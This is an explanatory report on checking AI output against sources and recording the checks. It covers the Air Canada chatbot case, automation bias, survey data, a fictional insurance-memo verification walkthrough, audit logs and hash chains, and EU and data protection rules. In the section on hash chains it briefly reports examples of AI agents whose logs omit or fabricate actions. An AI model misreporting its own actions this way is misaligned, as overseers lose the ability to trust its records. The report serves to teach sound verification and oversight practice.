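# Checking AI output against several sources and recording the checks: procedures and what they achieve

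## Why AI output is checked, and what counts as a check

Organisations use AI to draft police reports, summarise medical notes, research case law and answer questions about benefits and refunds. Some of this output informs consequential decisions, meaning those with serious or hard-to-reverse effects on people, such as an arrest, a treatment, a court ruling or a denied claim. A growing number of organisations therefore ask someone to check the output against other sources before anyone acts on it, and to record the check.

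A dispute over an air fare shows why AI output is checked. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced prices some airlines offer to people travelling because of a death in the family. He read in its reply that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact the airline gave no reduction for journeys already made. He could not have told from the wording alone that the rule was false. It was short, definite and plausible, and the 90-day limit made it sound, if anything, better informed than the true rule.

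Moffatt bought his tickets, and Air Canada later refused him the refund. He took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia and won in 2024. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people use such systems. It held the company responsible even though the correct policy was elsewhere on the same website. Air Canada did not describe the software to the tribunal, so it is unclear whether a modern language model wrote the reply. The error still fits the current meaning of "hallucination", which is false content that an AI model presents as fact. The term covers a wrong refund rule as well as a made-up court case.

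### Why a careful reading misses the errors

Readers use a human writer's style as a rough guide to what the writer knows, because someone who does not know a subject tends to hedge or get the vocabulary wrong. Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, build text out of likely continuations, and a false sentence can be just as likely as a true one. Correct and hallucinated answers can therefore be equally fluent, confident and coherent, as Blanchard and colleagues point out. Reading more slowly helps catch errors only if the reader already knows the answer or the text contradicts itself.

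References make the problem worse. A footnote in a human draft usually means that somebody found a document, but a model can generate an author, title and page number the same way it generates any other text. The document may not exist, or may be about something else. Lawyers in several countries have filed briefs containing such references. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists citations, tidy structure and assertive phrasing among the features that lead people to credit a model with expertise. A reader who sees a reference but doesn't open it can therefore become more confident in a claim without having any more evidence for it.

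That reassurance is small but measurable. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with or without indications of confidence or sources. The indications slightly shifted people's perceptions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The researchers also interviewed eight users, one of whom took a high confidence rating to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

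Her reasoning is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it missed, because a machine produced it. The term comes from psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s. It covers two kinds of error that need different remedies. A claims officer may accept a wrong date from an AI summary, which comparing the summary with the file will correct. The officer may also overlook a medical letter because the summary left it out, and checking the summary line by line will not reveal the omission.

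Ibrahim and colleagues argue that when a task demands more time and attention than people have, they may fall back on the model's output even if they have the expertise to do otherwise. Laziness is therefore not the only explanation for overreliance. They also examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that overreliance accounted for a sustained share of them from 2015 to 2025. This finding depends on what people chose to report, and on labels that three language models assigned and one of the researchers validated.

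### What counts as a check

Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that studies often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with at least one other source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without checking anything. By this definition of verification, rereading the draft or glancing at a confidence score is not a check. A check can also fail. Moffatt could have opened the airline's policy page, skimmed it and kept the same mistaken belief.

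Which source a checker uses matters as much as whether they check. A primary source is the document, dataset or witness where a fact originates, such as an airline's own fare policy or a laboratory's result. A discharge letter that mentions the result is only a report of it. To establish what a policy contains, reading the policy is enough, and further sources add nothing.

Many important claims cannot be checked against such a document. To check a claim that the man in a video is a particular suspect, an investigator can only look for corroboration, which is support from another source. Corroboration is stronger when the sources are more independent, and sources are independent when their errors have no common cause. If two travel blogs both copied the 90-day rule from the chatbot, their agreement would add nothing to the rule's credibility. This problem is usually called correlated errors,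 which are mistakes that two sources, models or human checkers tend to make on the same items.

### The records that a check leaves

Four kinds of record can document a check, but organisations often keep only one and speak as though they had all four. The table applies each kind to the refund reply, as if an airline employee had reviewed it.

| Record | What it contains | For the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
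| Source record | Each claim, tied to the exact passage supporting it | The 90-day rule beside a paragraph of the fare policy |
| Verification record | Who checked which claim, when, against what, with what result | The employee's name, the date, the policy page, "does not match" |
| System log | What software saves automatically, such as prompts, outputs, versions and times | The passenger's question, the full reply, the chatbot's version, the time |
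| Attestation | A signed statement that someone did the checking | "I have reviewed this reply for accuracy", with a signature |

Together, these records form an audit trail if the organisation keeps them so that an outsider can reconstruct the decision. Some require much more than others from the person filling them in. An employee compiling the source record would have had to look for a passage supporting the 90-day rule and would not have found one, whereas an attestation requires only a signature.

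Jeffrey Stephan, who signed foreclosure papers for the American lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in depositions in 2009 and 2010 that he signed around 10,000 documents a month. Working eight-hour days, he would have had about a minute for each. Some of the documents were affidavits, sworn statements for use in court, in which he claimed to know the facts personally when he did not. A judge holding one of these affidavits could not tell it from an honest one. A reviewer can likewise click a "reviewed" button beneath an AI draft without checking it, and can do so even faster.

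The practices behind these records are older than AI. During the Watergate affair, editors at the *Washington Post* wanted two sources for a serious allegation before printing it. Since 2007, a directive has required American intelligence analysts to cite the sources of their finished reports. Financial auditors keep working papers that should let an experienced auditor unconnected to the job follow what they did and concluded. Many hospitals ask two nurses to sign for high-risk drugs. These practices do not all protect against the same things. A reporter can satisfy a two-source rule without leaving a record that an outsider could inspect. Two nurses' signatures do leave a record, but it doesn't show how the second nurse checked.

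### What a record of checking is for

A record of the checks can help catch errors before the decision, if writing it forces a comparison that nobody would otherwise have made. It can make people more careful, since someone who expects to show their working may read more closely. Months later, it can let a defendant's lawyer or a patient's family reconstruct what happened. It can also assign responsibility by attaching a person's name to the decision.

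Each purpose needs its own evidence. To learn whether a procedure catches errors, a researcher has to count the false claims that reach the decision with and without it; completed forms do not show this. To assess carefulness, the researcher can compare how people behave when they expect to account for themselves with how they behave when they do not. To test reconstruction, the researcher can give the file to a stranger and ask which passage supported which claim. For responsibility, the evidence is who pays or loses a licence when the claim turns out to be false.

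A record can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. A system log is excellent for reconstructing what happened, but it only helps catch errors if somebody reads it in time. Organisations like attestations because they assign responsibility whether or not anyone checked the output.

Assigning responsibility is still useful. Moffatt won compensation because the tribunal could attribute the error to the company. From that case and from sanctions against lawyers, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not only on whether they disclosed that it might be wrong. But a signature can also shift blame from the organisation that bought the system to the clerk who had two minutes to review its output.

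### How often workers say they check

The most useful survey on this question is still University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. When asked how often they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information, 34 per cent of employees answered never, 24 per cent rarely, and 42 per cent sometimes or more often. When asked how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56 per cent chose "most of the time" or "always", 40 per cent "rarely" or "sometimes", and 4 per cent "never".

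So most employees who use AI say that they usually check its output, and most also admit to having relied on it without checking at least once. The two answers are compatible, but the figure of 66 per cent, which combines those who do this "rarely" with those who do it "sometimes or more", has been misreported. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) gives it as the share of employees who trust AI output without checking it, which suggests that two-thirds never check. Employees had actually been asked whether they had ever done so. Anyone who took the number from the later paper could cite a real study and still be wrong about what employees had answered.

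The same paper also cites the consultancy EY, which found in its index that fewer than one in three users verify AI-generated content.

None of the newer surveys repeats the Melbourne questions. The closest is a survey of over 1,000 employed American adults by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé builder. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35 per cent of those respondents said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that 86 per cent of 20,000 knowledge workers who use AI, surveyed in ten markets, said they treat its output as a starting point and not a final answer. That describes an attitude, and respondents could sincerely agree with it without checking the output.

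Checking seems to take up working time. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 11,749 managers, leaders and other white-collar employees, 52 per cent agreed that AI had increased the time spent reviewing and correcting its output, and 25 per cent disagreed.

Seniority may have the opposite effect. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 American office workers who use AI. About a third of executives and about a third of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3 per cent of staff without managerial duties. If their behaviour matches their answers, the people who sign off decisions are more willing to defer to AI than the people who prepare them. Peck notes that the survey did not measure whether executives follow AI's advice.

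Surveys of the public produce higher figures, largely because they count anyone who checks at least some of the time. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, questioned 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and about three-quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they check at least some of the time. Most of the 1,000 American AI users whom Warren and colleagues surveyed also said they verify answers at least some of the time, but they do so selectively, depending on the context. Selective checking is sensible for a recipe, but for a consequential decision its value depends on whether people choose the right claims to check, which none of these figures measures.

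Self-report has deeper problems. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but University of Melbourne and KPMG caution that employees may still have understated their complacency, because people like to give respectable answers. Memory is also unreliable. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared 52 people's reports of their chatbot use with the chat histories they donated, and only 12 had correctly named their most frequent use. That study covered use rather than checking, but there is no obvious reason people would remember their checks any better.

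Respondents to these questionnaires may also mean different things by "verify". One may mean opening the primary source, another a quick web search, and a third reading the answer twice. Someone who checks and misses an error also gives the same answer as someone who finds it. Blanchard and colleagues suggest looking at behavioural traces instead, such as whether users consult a source or revise the answer. Software can log both, but the log will also include pages that users opened but did not read.

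## How a documented verification procedure works, step by step

In this fictional but ordinary case, an insurer pays Dana Holt, a warehouse supervisor with a back injury, £1,450 a month because she cannot work. For the first two years, she qualifies if she cannot do her own job. After that, she qualifies only if she cannot do any job that suits her training. In June 2026, an AI system processes her 140-page file of policy wording, medical letters, payroll statements and emails, and drafts a one-page memo recommending that the payments stop. Priya Nair, an assessor, has to check the memo before her manager decides.

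The closest published procedure is for accountants. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, ask the accountant to write down an estimate before seeing the model's answer. The accountant then reads the answer with a source location beside each claim, notes any disagreement or missing evidence, and signs a final conclusion. Before seeing the model's answer, Nair likewise skims the file and notes that she expects the payments to continue, with 60 per cent confidence. This step may not help, because a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor, as Huang and colleagues point out.

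### Splitting the memo and ranking its claims

One sentence in the memo reads: "Ms Holt's surgeon examined her on 12 May and found that she can sit for up to four hours a day with breaks, so she could take the desk job her employer has open." Nair lists the date, the finding and the vacancy as separate facts, because any of them could be false while the others are true. She leaves the conclusion that Ms Holt could take the job for her manager to judge, because no document can settle whether four hours of sitting is enough for it.

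Software can split the memo into claims. Reviewers for *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) audited 500 claims extracted from AI-written investment memos. The claim boundaries were right in 96 per cent of cases, and every claim kept its intended meaning. That is good enough for a first pass, but Nair should still compare the list with the memo, because any fact missing from the list will not be checked.

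She then ranks the claims by whether the recommendation would change if each claim were false, and whether the insurer could undo the harm afterwards. The minutes in the table are rough guesses that assume the checker knows this kind of file.

| Claim in the memo | Stakes | Where to check it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stricter test has applied since 3 March 2026 | High | Policy and payments ledger | 12 |
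| The surgeon found that she can sit for up to four hours a day with breaks | High | Surgeon's report | 8 |
| She has returned to part-time work | High | Employer's payroll | 15 |
| No medical evidence since the surgeon's report shows that she cannot work | High | Every later medical document | 25 |
| She stopped work on 3 March 2024 | Medium | Employer's absence record | 3 |
| She missed an assessment on 4 June | Medium | Clinic's attendance sheet | 5 |
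| Her employer has a desk job open | Medium | Employer's letter | 5 |
| Payments can stop 14 days after notice | Medium | Policy | 3 |
| She receives £1,450 a month | Low | Payments ledger | 2 |
| The surgeon examined her on 12 May | Low | Surgeon's report | 2 |

Claims are ranked by what an error would change, not by how important they sound. The date of the stricter test ranks high, although it looks like a formality, because Holt's ability to do a desk job is irrelevant until that test applies, so the whole recommendation depends on the date. The monthly amount ranks lower because a wrong figure in the memo would not change the money she receives.

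### Opening the primary source

The memo cites clause 4.2 of the policy for the date when the stricter test begins. The clause exists and is about that test, so a quick look would satisfy most readers. Nair reads it to the end and finds that the test changes "after 24 months of benefit payments". The AI system had counted from the day Holt stopped work, but payments began 26 weeks later, on 1 September 2024, so the stricter test does not apply until 1 September 2026. The memo's date is therefore wrong, and its case for stopping the payments in June fails.

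Finding the right number in the wrong table can also mislead a checker. Huang and colleagues ran a search program over the 2024 annual reports of three banks, 1,406 pages in all, to find the source pages of 18 figures. It ranked the right page first for 13 of them and in the top three for all 18. One of the five misses was a figure of £36 million that Barclays had set aside against losses on its least troubled British mortgages. The program's top result was a page with a table of adjustments for economic uncertainty, whose total was also £36 million. The entry in that table for the same class of mortgages was £7 million. A checker who saw the right number beside the right year and unit could easily have confirmed the claim from the wrong table. Huang and colleagues therefore want a record to identify the document version, page, table, row, column, period and unit as well as the figure. In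 three of the other four misses, the program had found the same balance repeated elsewhere in the report, so an unexpected page doesn't prove an error.

Nair can't check the claim that no later medical evidence supports Holt by opening a single passage, so she has to go through everything that arrived after the surgeon's report. She finds a pain clinic's letter of 28 May, stored as a scanned image, that the AI system had missed. The letter describes Holt as unfit for any work until August.

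Checking the memo against the documents the system retrieved would not have exposed this error. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an answer can go wrong: it may not match the retrieved evidence, the system may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the underlying data may be faulty. In one example, a food-science chatbot was asked why spinach is good for gout. It recognised gout, but not spinach, as something to look up, and the only visible sign was a missing row in a table. Lee, Lam and colleagues also found that users cannot check a fact that is missing both from what the system retrieved and from what they know. This limit applies to Nair, since if the pain clinic had never sent its letter to the insurer, only Holt could have told Nair about it.

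### Tracing the second source

The memo cites two letters as evidence of Holt's return to part-time work, one from her GP and one from her physiotherapist. They amount to one source, because the physiotherapist was relying on the GP. The physiotherapist wrote that "the GP notes a return to part-time work", which misreports the GP's statement that Holt "hopes to return part-time in July". The employer's payroll shows no wages since March 2024.

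The same physiotherapist had also timed how long Holt could sit, so the letter is a primary source for that fact and gives the surgeon's finding some separate support. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard for describing where information came from, treats "primary source" as a relation because a document can be a primary source for one thing but not for another.

Footnotes hide differences in the quality of sources. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes AI-written reports that cited Apple's official filing for a figure on its sales, but a post on the social network X for one on Amazon's advertising growth. A checker should then check the Amazon figure against the company's own results.

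### Recording the result

Nair fills in a verification record as she goes. It also serves as the source record, because it lists each claim beside its source passage. These are three of her ten entries.

| Field | Confirmed | Corrected | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The surgeon found that she can sit for up to four hours a day with breaks | The stricter test has applied since 3 March 2026 | She has returned to part-time work |
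| Exact passage | "Sitting tolerance up to four hours daily, with breaks" (surgeon's report, p. 3) | "after 24 months of benefit payments" (policy, clause 4.2) | "She hopes to return part-time in July" (GP's letter, 2 June, p. 1) |
| How it was found | Read the full report | Followed the memo's citation, then read all of section 4 | Searched the file for "part-time", then read both letters |
| Origin of the second source | Physiotherapist's own timed test; both rely partly on what Holt says about her pain | None needed for the wording; date of first payment from the ledger | Physiotherapist's letter, which repeats the GP's |
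| Checker | P. Nair | P. Nair | P. Nair |
| Time | 22 June 2026, 10:05 | 22 June 2026, 10:20 | 22 June 2026, 10:40 |
| Result | Confirmed | Corrected to 1 September 2026 | Dropped |
| Reason | Wording matches | Memo counted from the last day worked; payments began on 1 September 2024 | The GP reported a hope, and payroll shows no wages |

"Confirmed" here means only that the surgeon wrote this, not that the surgeon was right. The reason field takes the longest to fill in and is the most useful to an outsider. If the record contained only the word "corrected", Holt's lawyer would know that something had changed but could not judge whether the change was sound.

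### Resolving conflicts

Some conflicts disappear on inspection. *Deep FinResearch Bench* examined claims that a model had marked as errors and found that the discrepancies generally came from rounding or from sources that disagreed. Nair first checks that both documents refer to the same date and use the same unit and definition. If one copies or summarizes the other, she follows the original.

The surgeon's and the pain clinic's findings are harder to reconcile. Each examined Holt independently, and they disagree about what she can do. It is not Nair's place to choose between them. Huang and colleagues require every contested claim to end with one of three outcomes: someone has addressed the problem, someone has accepted the claim and given a reason, or the decision has to wait. Nair asks the insurer's medical officer to look at both letters before September and puts both findings in the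 memo.

A good form also allows the answer "cannot tell". Nair cannot find the attendance sheet for the assessment on 4 June, so she has no evidence that Holt attended or that she stayed away. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a similar case. A firm requires a person to approve certain emails before an AI agent sends them, but for one email there is no record of approval because the server's log for that hour was lost. Zhao argues that the verdict should be "undecidable", with the missing record named, rather than "violation", because the approval may have been given. Nair writes "cannot tell: no attendance sheet" and asks the clinic for the sheet.

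### The second check and the sign-off

A colleague, Tom Okafor, now checks the four high-stakes claims. He gets the memo's original wording and the file but not Nair's form, so he has to find clause 4.2 and the ledger himself. This is an independent check, meaning that the second checker has not been told the first checker's result. If Nair had shown him her form and asked whether he agreed, it would have been a primed check, in which the second checker already knows that result. Okafor and Nair then compare forms and reopen the source together wherever the forms differ. They can still make the same error, for instance if the ledger itself is wrong.

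The last step is the attestation, in which Nair's manager signs a revised memo that now recommends that payments continue and that the insurer review the case in September. The signature should cover one exact version of the memo and list what is still unresolved. Zhao illustrates the problem with vaguer approvals in another constructed example, in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the exact attachment. No such approval exists, and the click shows only that somebody using that account confirmed something.

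### What the software should save

An investigator needs both Nair's form, which documents the checking, and a system log, which documents how the memo came about. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what standing instructions and settings it had, who approved them and whether anyone made an emergency change. They write that in many organisations such details are scattered across configuration files, tracking tools and emails.

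For Holt's memo, the log should contain:

- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the assessor never sees
- the first draft exactly as the model produced it
- the version of the model that answered
- the documents that the system retrieved
- every later edit, with its author and time

The list of retrieved documents would show at once that the pain clinic's letter was not among them. The first draft matters because a reader has to compare it with the final memo to see who wrote the wrong date and who removed it.

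Common logging formats have fields for much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises software logs, and its *Gen AI* list includes fields for prompts, outputs, retrieved documents and the use of other software tools. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which can differ. But under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should not save prompts and outputs by default, because they are often long and sensitive. An insurer that kept this default would know that a model had answered and how long the answer was, but not what it contained.

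Keeping everything is risky because prompts about Holt contain her medical history. OpenTelemetry suggests storing the text separately, under its own access controls, with only a reference in the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes another design, which makes content unreadable after a set period but keeps proof that it existed and of what was decided. How long an insurer must keep such logs is partly a legal question.

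*Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) observes that existing logging standards are built around the call to the model and omit the user's own assessment. *LLMography* (2026) notes that general models of provenance, the history of where information came from, do not specify how to record corrections, rejected suggestions or human validation. The audit trail will therefore include Nair's reasons only if the insurer provides a form for them.

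### Representing where a statement came from

A program can store the tracing that Nair did by hand. In PROV, the standard from the web standards body W3C, there are entities (such as a letter or a claim), activities (such as drafting) and agents (people, organisations or software with some responsibility). Named relations connect them. Holt's supposed return to work looks like this:

```
wasDerivedFrom(physio-letter, gp-letter)
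wasDerivedFrom(work-claim, gp-letter)
wasDerivedFrom(work-claim, physio-letter)
wasAttributedTo(work-claim, ai-system)
```

In the first three lines, the later item comes before the item it was based on. Tracing the claim back along either route leads to the GP's letter, so a program could warn that the two sources share an origin. But it could do this only if somebody had entered the first line, which the AI system had no reason to do.

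W3C deliberately leaves open when one thing counts as derived from another. In its example, a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the picture does not derive from it. PROV's core relations also do not include "supports" or "contradicts". This matters because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, explains, a document can influence a conclusion without justifying it. Clause 4.2, for example, contradicts the memo's date but may well have influenced it.

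### Making later changes visible

The insurer could also alter the record after a complaint. A common protection uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from a piece of text. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, the number *n*, the content of entry *n*)

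H computes the fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes the return-to-work entry from "dropped" to "confirmed", its content no longer matches its stored hash. If they replace that hash too, the next entry's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small program that links the records of every step from source document to human sign-off. In a test, it took only about 22 microseconds per entry and detected all 2,000 edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings. The method guarantees that result if the code is correct, so the test checked whether the code was correct.

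Someone who controls the whole file can still recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards. To rule this out, an outsider must hold a copy of a recent hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists trusted timestamping services and public logs among the options, and notes that a log run by the organisation requires trust in that organisation. The insurer could simply print the latest hash on its decision letter to Holt.

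An intact chain can also be incomplete. Zhao gives the example of an agent whose signed log passes every test and lists three emails, while the mail server recorded four from the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in an agent's log. A hash chain over the log caught none of them, but a separate log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28.

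None of these techniques shows that Nair read clause 4.2. A log can show only that she opened the policy, and a hash can show only that nobody has changed her entry since. Huang and colleagues built a program to check that their records were complete and consistent. When they gave it a record whose written claim and structured fields referred to different figures, the record passed. They warn that a "supported" label and a sign-off can both be false in a record that satisfies every rule. The best evidence that Nair read the clause is that she found the error, so there would be no such evidence if the memo had been correct.

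### What the checking costs

Checking all ten claims takes 80 minutes, according to the guesses in the first table. The other steps add 10 minutes for Nair's first estimate, 10 for splitting and ranking, 20 for filling in the form, 80 for a second check of everything, 10 for comparing the forms and 5 for signing. The total is 215 minutes, more than three and a half hours for a one-page memo. If Nair could write such a memo herself in two hours, using the AI system would have saved no time.

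One way to save time is to check claims in proportion to their stakes. In *AI Output* (Hom, 2026), an internal auditor at the insurer MetLife gives low-stakes internal work a quick check and reviews by hand anything that feeds a key decision. She opens every source and verifies numbers herself. If Nair skips the two low-stakes claims and Okafor checks only the four high-stakes ones, the total drops to 187 minutes. The saving is small because the high-stakes claims also take the longest to check.

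Spot audits save more time. If Okafor re-checks one memo in five, chosen at random, the average falls to 131 minutes. But four claimants in five then depend on a single checker, which is hard to defend when the decision would end someone's income. The insurer could keep the second check for every memo that recommends stopping payments and sample the rest. If one memo in ten recommends stopping them, the average is about 137 minutes.

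Software may do part of the first check, especially for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined misattributed numbers in papers written by AI agents, recommends having a fixed-rule program certify what it can and a language model sort the rest for human review. The program certified about half of the numbers that people could trace to their source. When the language model classified an uncertified number as traceable, it was right only 80 per cent of the time, so a person should check its classifications.

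### The objection that checking becomes a ceremony

After fifty correct memos, Nair may start filling in the form from the memo instead of the file. Huang and colleagues concede that mandatory verification can "become ceremonial". Rochia, a former compliance officer, argues in *Don't Trust. Verify* (2026) that this is the normal outcome, because analysts under time pressure judge whether an answer looks plausible and their employers reward them for approving it quickly. He wants organisations to verify the reasoning behind an output, including its assumptions and the alternatives considered. That is reasonable for a judgement such as Holt's fitness for desk work, but excessive for the date of the stricter test, which Nair could correct without knowing how the model had arrived at it.

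One approach is to ask for details that are hard to supply without opening the source, such as the exact passage and a reason. This works less well than it used to, because an AI system can fill in both convincingly. Another is to show people the evidence before the answer. Lee and colleagues first gave five students a chatbot that showed evidence in tables beside the answer, and saw signs that they anchored on the answer and trusted the tables too much. They then built a version that shows the evidence first. Six people with food-science experience used it, and some inspected the evidence before the answer and traced discrepancies back to it. With so few users and no comparison group, the study cannot show how many more errors such a design would catch.

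Asking for fewer checks may also help. Zhao suggests that approving an agent's actions one at a time may encourage automation bias, and prefers a single approval for a clearly defined batch. Similarly, Nair would check four claims carefully rather than tick ten boxes.

Random audits make it risky to fake checks, provided that the auditor reopens the sources rather than just inspecting the forms. If one memo in five is audited, a checker who invents every record has an 89 per cent chance of facing an audit within ten memos. For a checker who invents one record in ten, the chance that an audit covers a fake record is 18 per cent after ten memos and 87 per cent after a hundred.

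The insurer could also measure the checking directly by planting errors, such as a changed date or notice period, in some practice memos and counting how many the checkers find. Zhao proposes a similar test for audits of AI agents but has not run it, and Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their protocol on working accountants.

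## What laws and professional standards require to be checked and recorded

Priya Nair's employer designed its own form, but in intelligence agencies and audit firms, directives or professional standards set part of what staff must check and record. These rules differ in whether anyone has to check a claim, how many people or sources a check requires, whether the checkers must record what they did, and who inspects the record. Courts and police forces have their own rules on signed certificates, face matches and AI-drafted reports.

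A rule's text is good evidence of what an authority requires, but it doesn't show what people do at work. Of the rules compared here, only those for financial audit have inspectors who regularly examine the files and publish how many fell short of the requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The strictest checking duty in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

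The requirement to check "separately" is weaker than it seems. Lawmakers explain in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, that both people may work for the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator. The article doesn't prohibit the operator from telling the second person what to expect, so a check influenced in this way would probably comply. Both people also look at the same images, so a close resemblance between the person on camera and a wanted man could mislead them both. The article requires a second person but not an independent source, such as a phone record placing the wanted man in another city.

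Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can end in an arrest or a deportation, need not follow the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. However, under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who search recorded footage for a face may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on the match. The article does not specify how much more they need. They must document each search in the police file and, if asked, show that record, except for sensitive operational details, to the authorities that enforce the Act and data protection law.

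The Act also requires automatic logs from every "high-risk" system, a legal category that includes software for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. For remote biometric identification, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires the logs to include at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced the match, and who verified the result. The last item is the closest the Act comes to requiring a verification record. The log must identify the two checkers but need not include what they compared or why they agreed.

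Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers have the same duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Disputes can take longer than that to resolve. A tribunal decided Jake Moffatt's claim about 15 months after his exchange with Air Canada's chatbot, and he could prove what he had read because he had kept a screenshot.

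The Act requires people to check individual outputs only for biometric identification. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using it must assign oversight to competent people. A benefits office could appoint a well-trained supervisor and still approve most recommendations without anyone reading them.

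*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs therefore fall short of Article 12 wherever people and AI decide together, because many failures arise in the handover between them. It proposes logging when authority passes between people and AI, when someone exercises oversight, how people correct mistakes and who is responsible for the final decision, and it applies this scheme to an invented hiring process and to Moffatt's case. A rejected job applicant would learn far more from such a log than from a list of prompts and outputs. The argument is less convincing as a reading of the law, because lawmakers required biometric logs to name the people who did the checking, which suggests that they deliberately left out a record of human checking elsewhere.

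### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

None of the duties described so far applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products, but the EU amended the Act in July to postpone them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products already under EU safety law.

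The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before those dates, unless their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could buy a recruitment tool in 2027 and use it for years without the logs that Article 12 describes.

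The parts of the Act that do apply have little to do with checking individual claims. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices and restricted live face recognition by police in public places. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* calls for a judge or an independent authority to approve each use of such face recognition. Organisations must also support the development of "AI literacy" among their staff. Before the July amendments weakened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

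National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that, in practice, enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority. Future of Privacy Forum found that several countries had yet to appoint one.

Companies may not be ready when the remaining duties take effect. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), gives a practitioner's impression rather than survey results. It describes teams that offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they would need to show who the reviewer is, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system went wrong. According to the article, most mid-sized companies have a data retention policy, but they often cannot show that it covers the AI system in question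 or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Data protection law

Until the postponed duties take effect, data protection law does more to make organisations document AI-assisted decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations can make such decisions in some cases, such as with the person's explicit consent, but must then offer human review and a chance to contest the decision.

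An organisation can keep a decision outside Article 22 by having a person really make it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection regulators wrote that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. They also told organisations to record in their risk assessments how far people are involved and at what stage.

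The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, went further in its guidance on AI, telling organisations to record whether anyone had asked for human intervention or contested a decision, and whether the decision changed as a result. It also warned that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

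This gives an employer a legal reason to keep a verification record. Nair's form would serve well because it contains a corrected date, a dropped claim and the passages that led her to both. Fifty confirmations in a row would not show whether the reviewer had been careful, since a careful reviewer of an accurate system also agrees with it nearly every time. The employer would then have to rely on the passages and reasons in the form.

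### Intelligence and the Curveball affair

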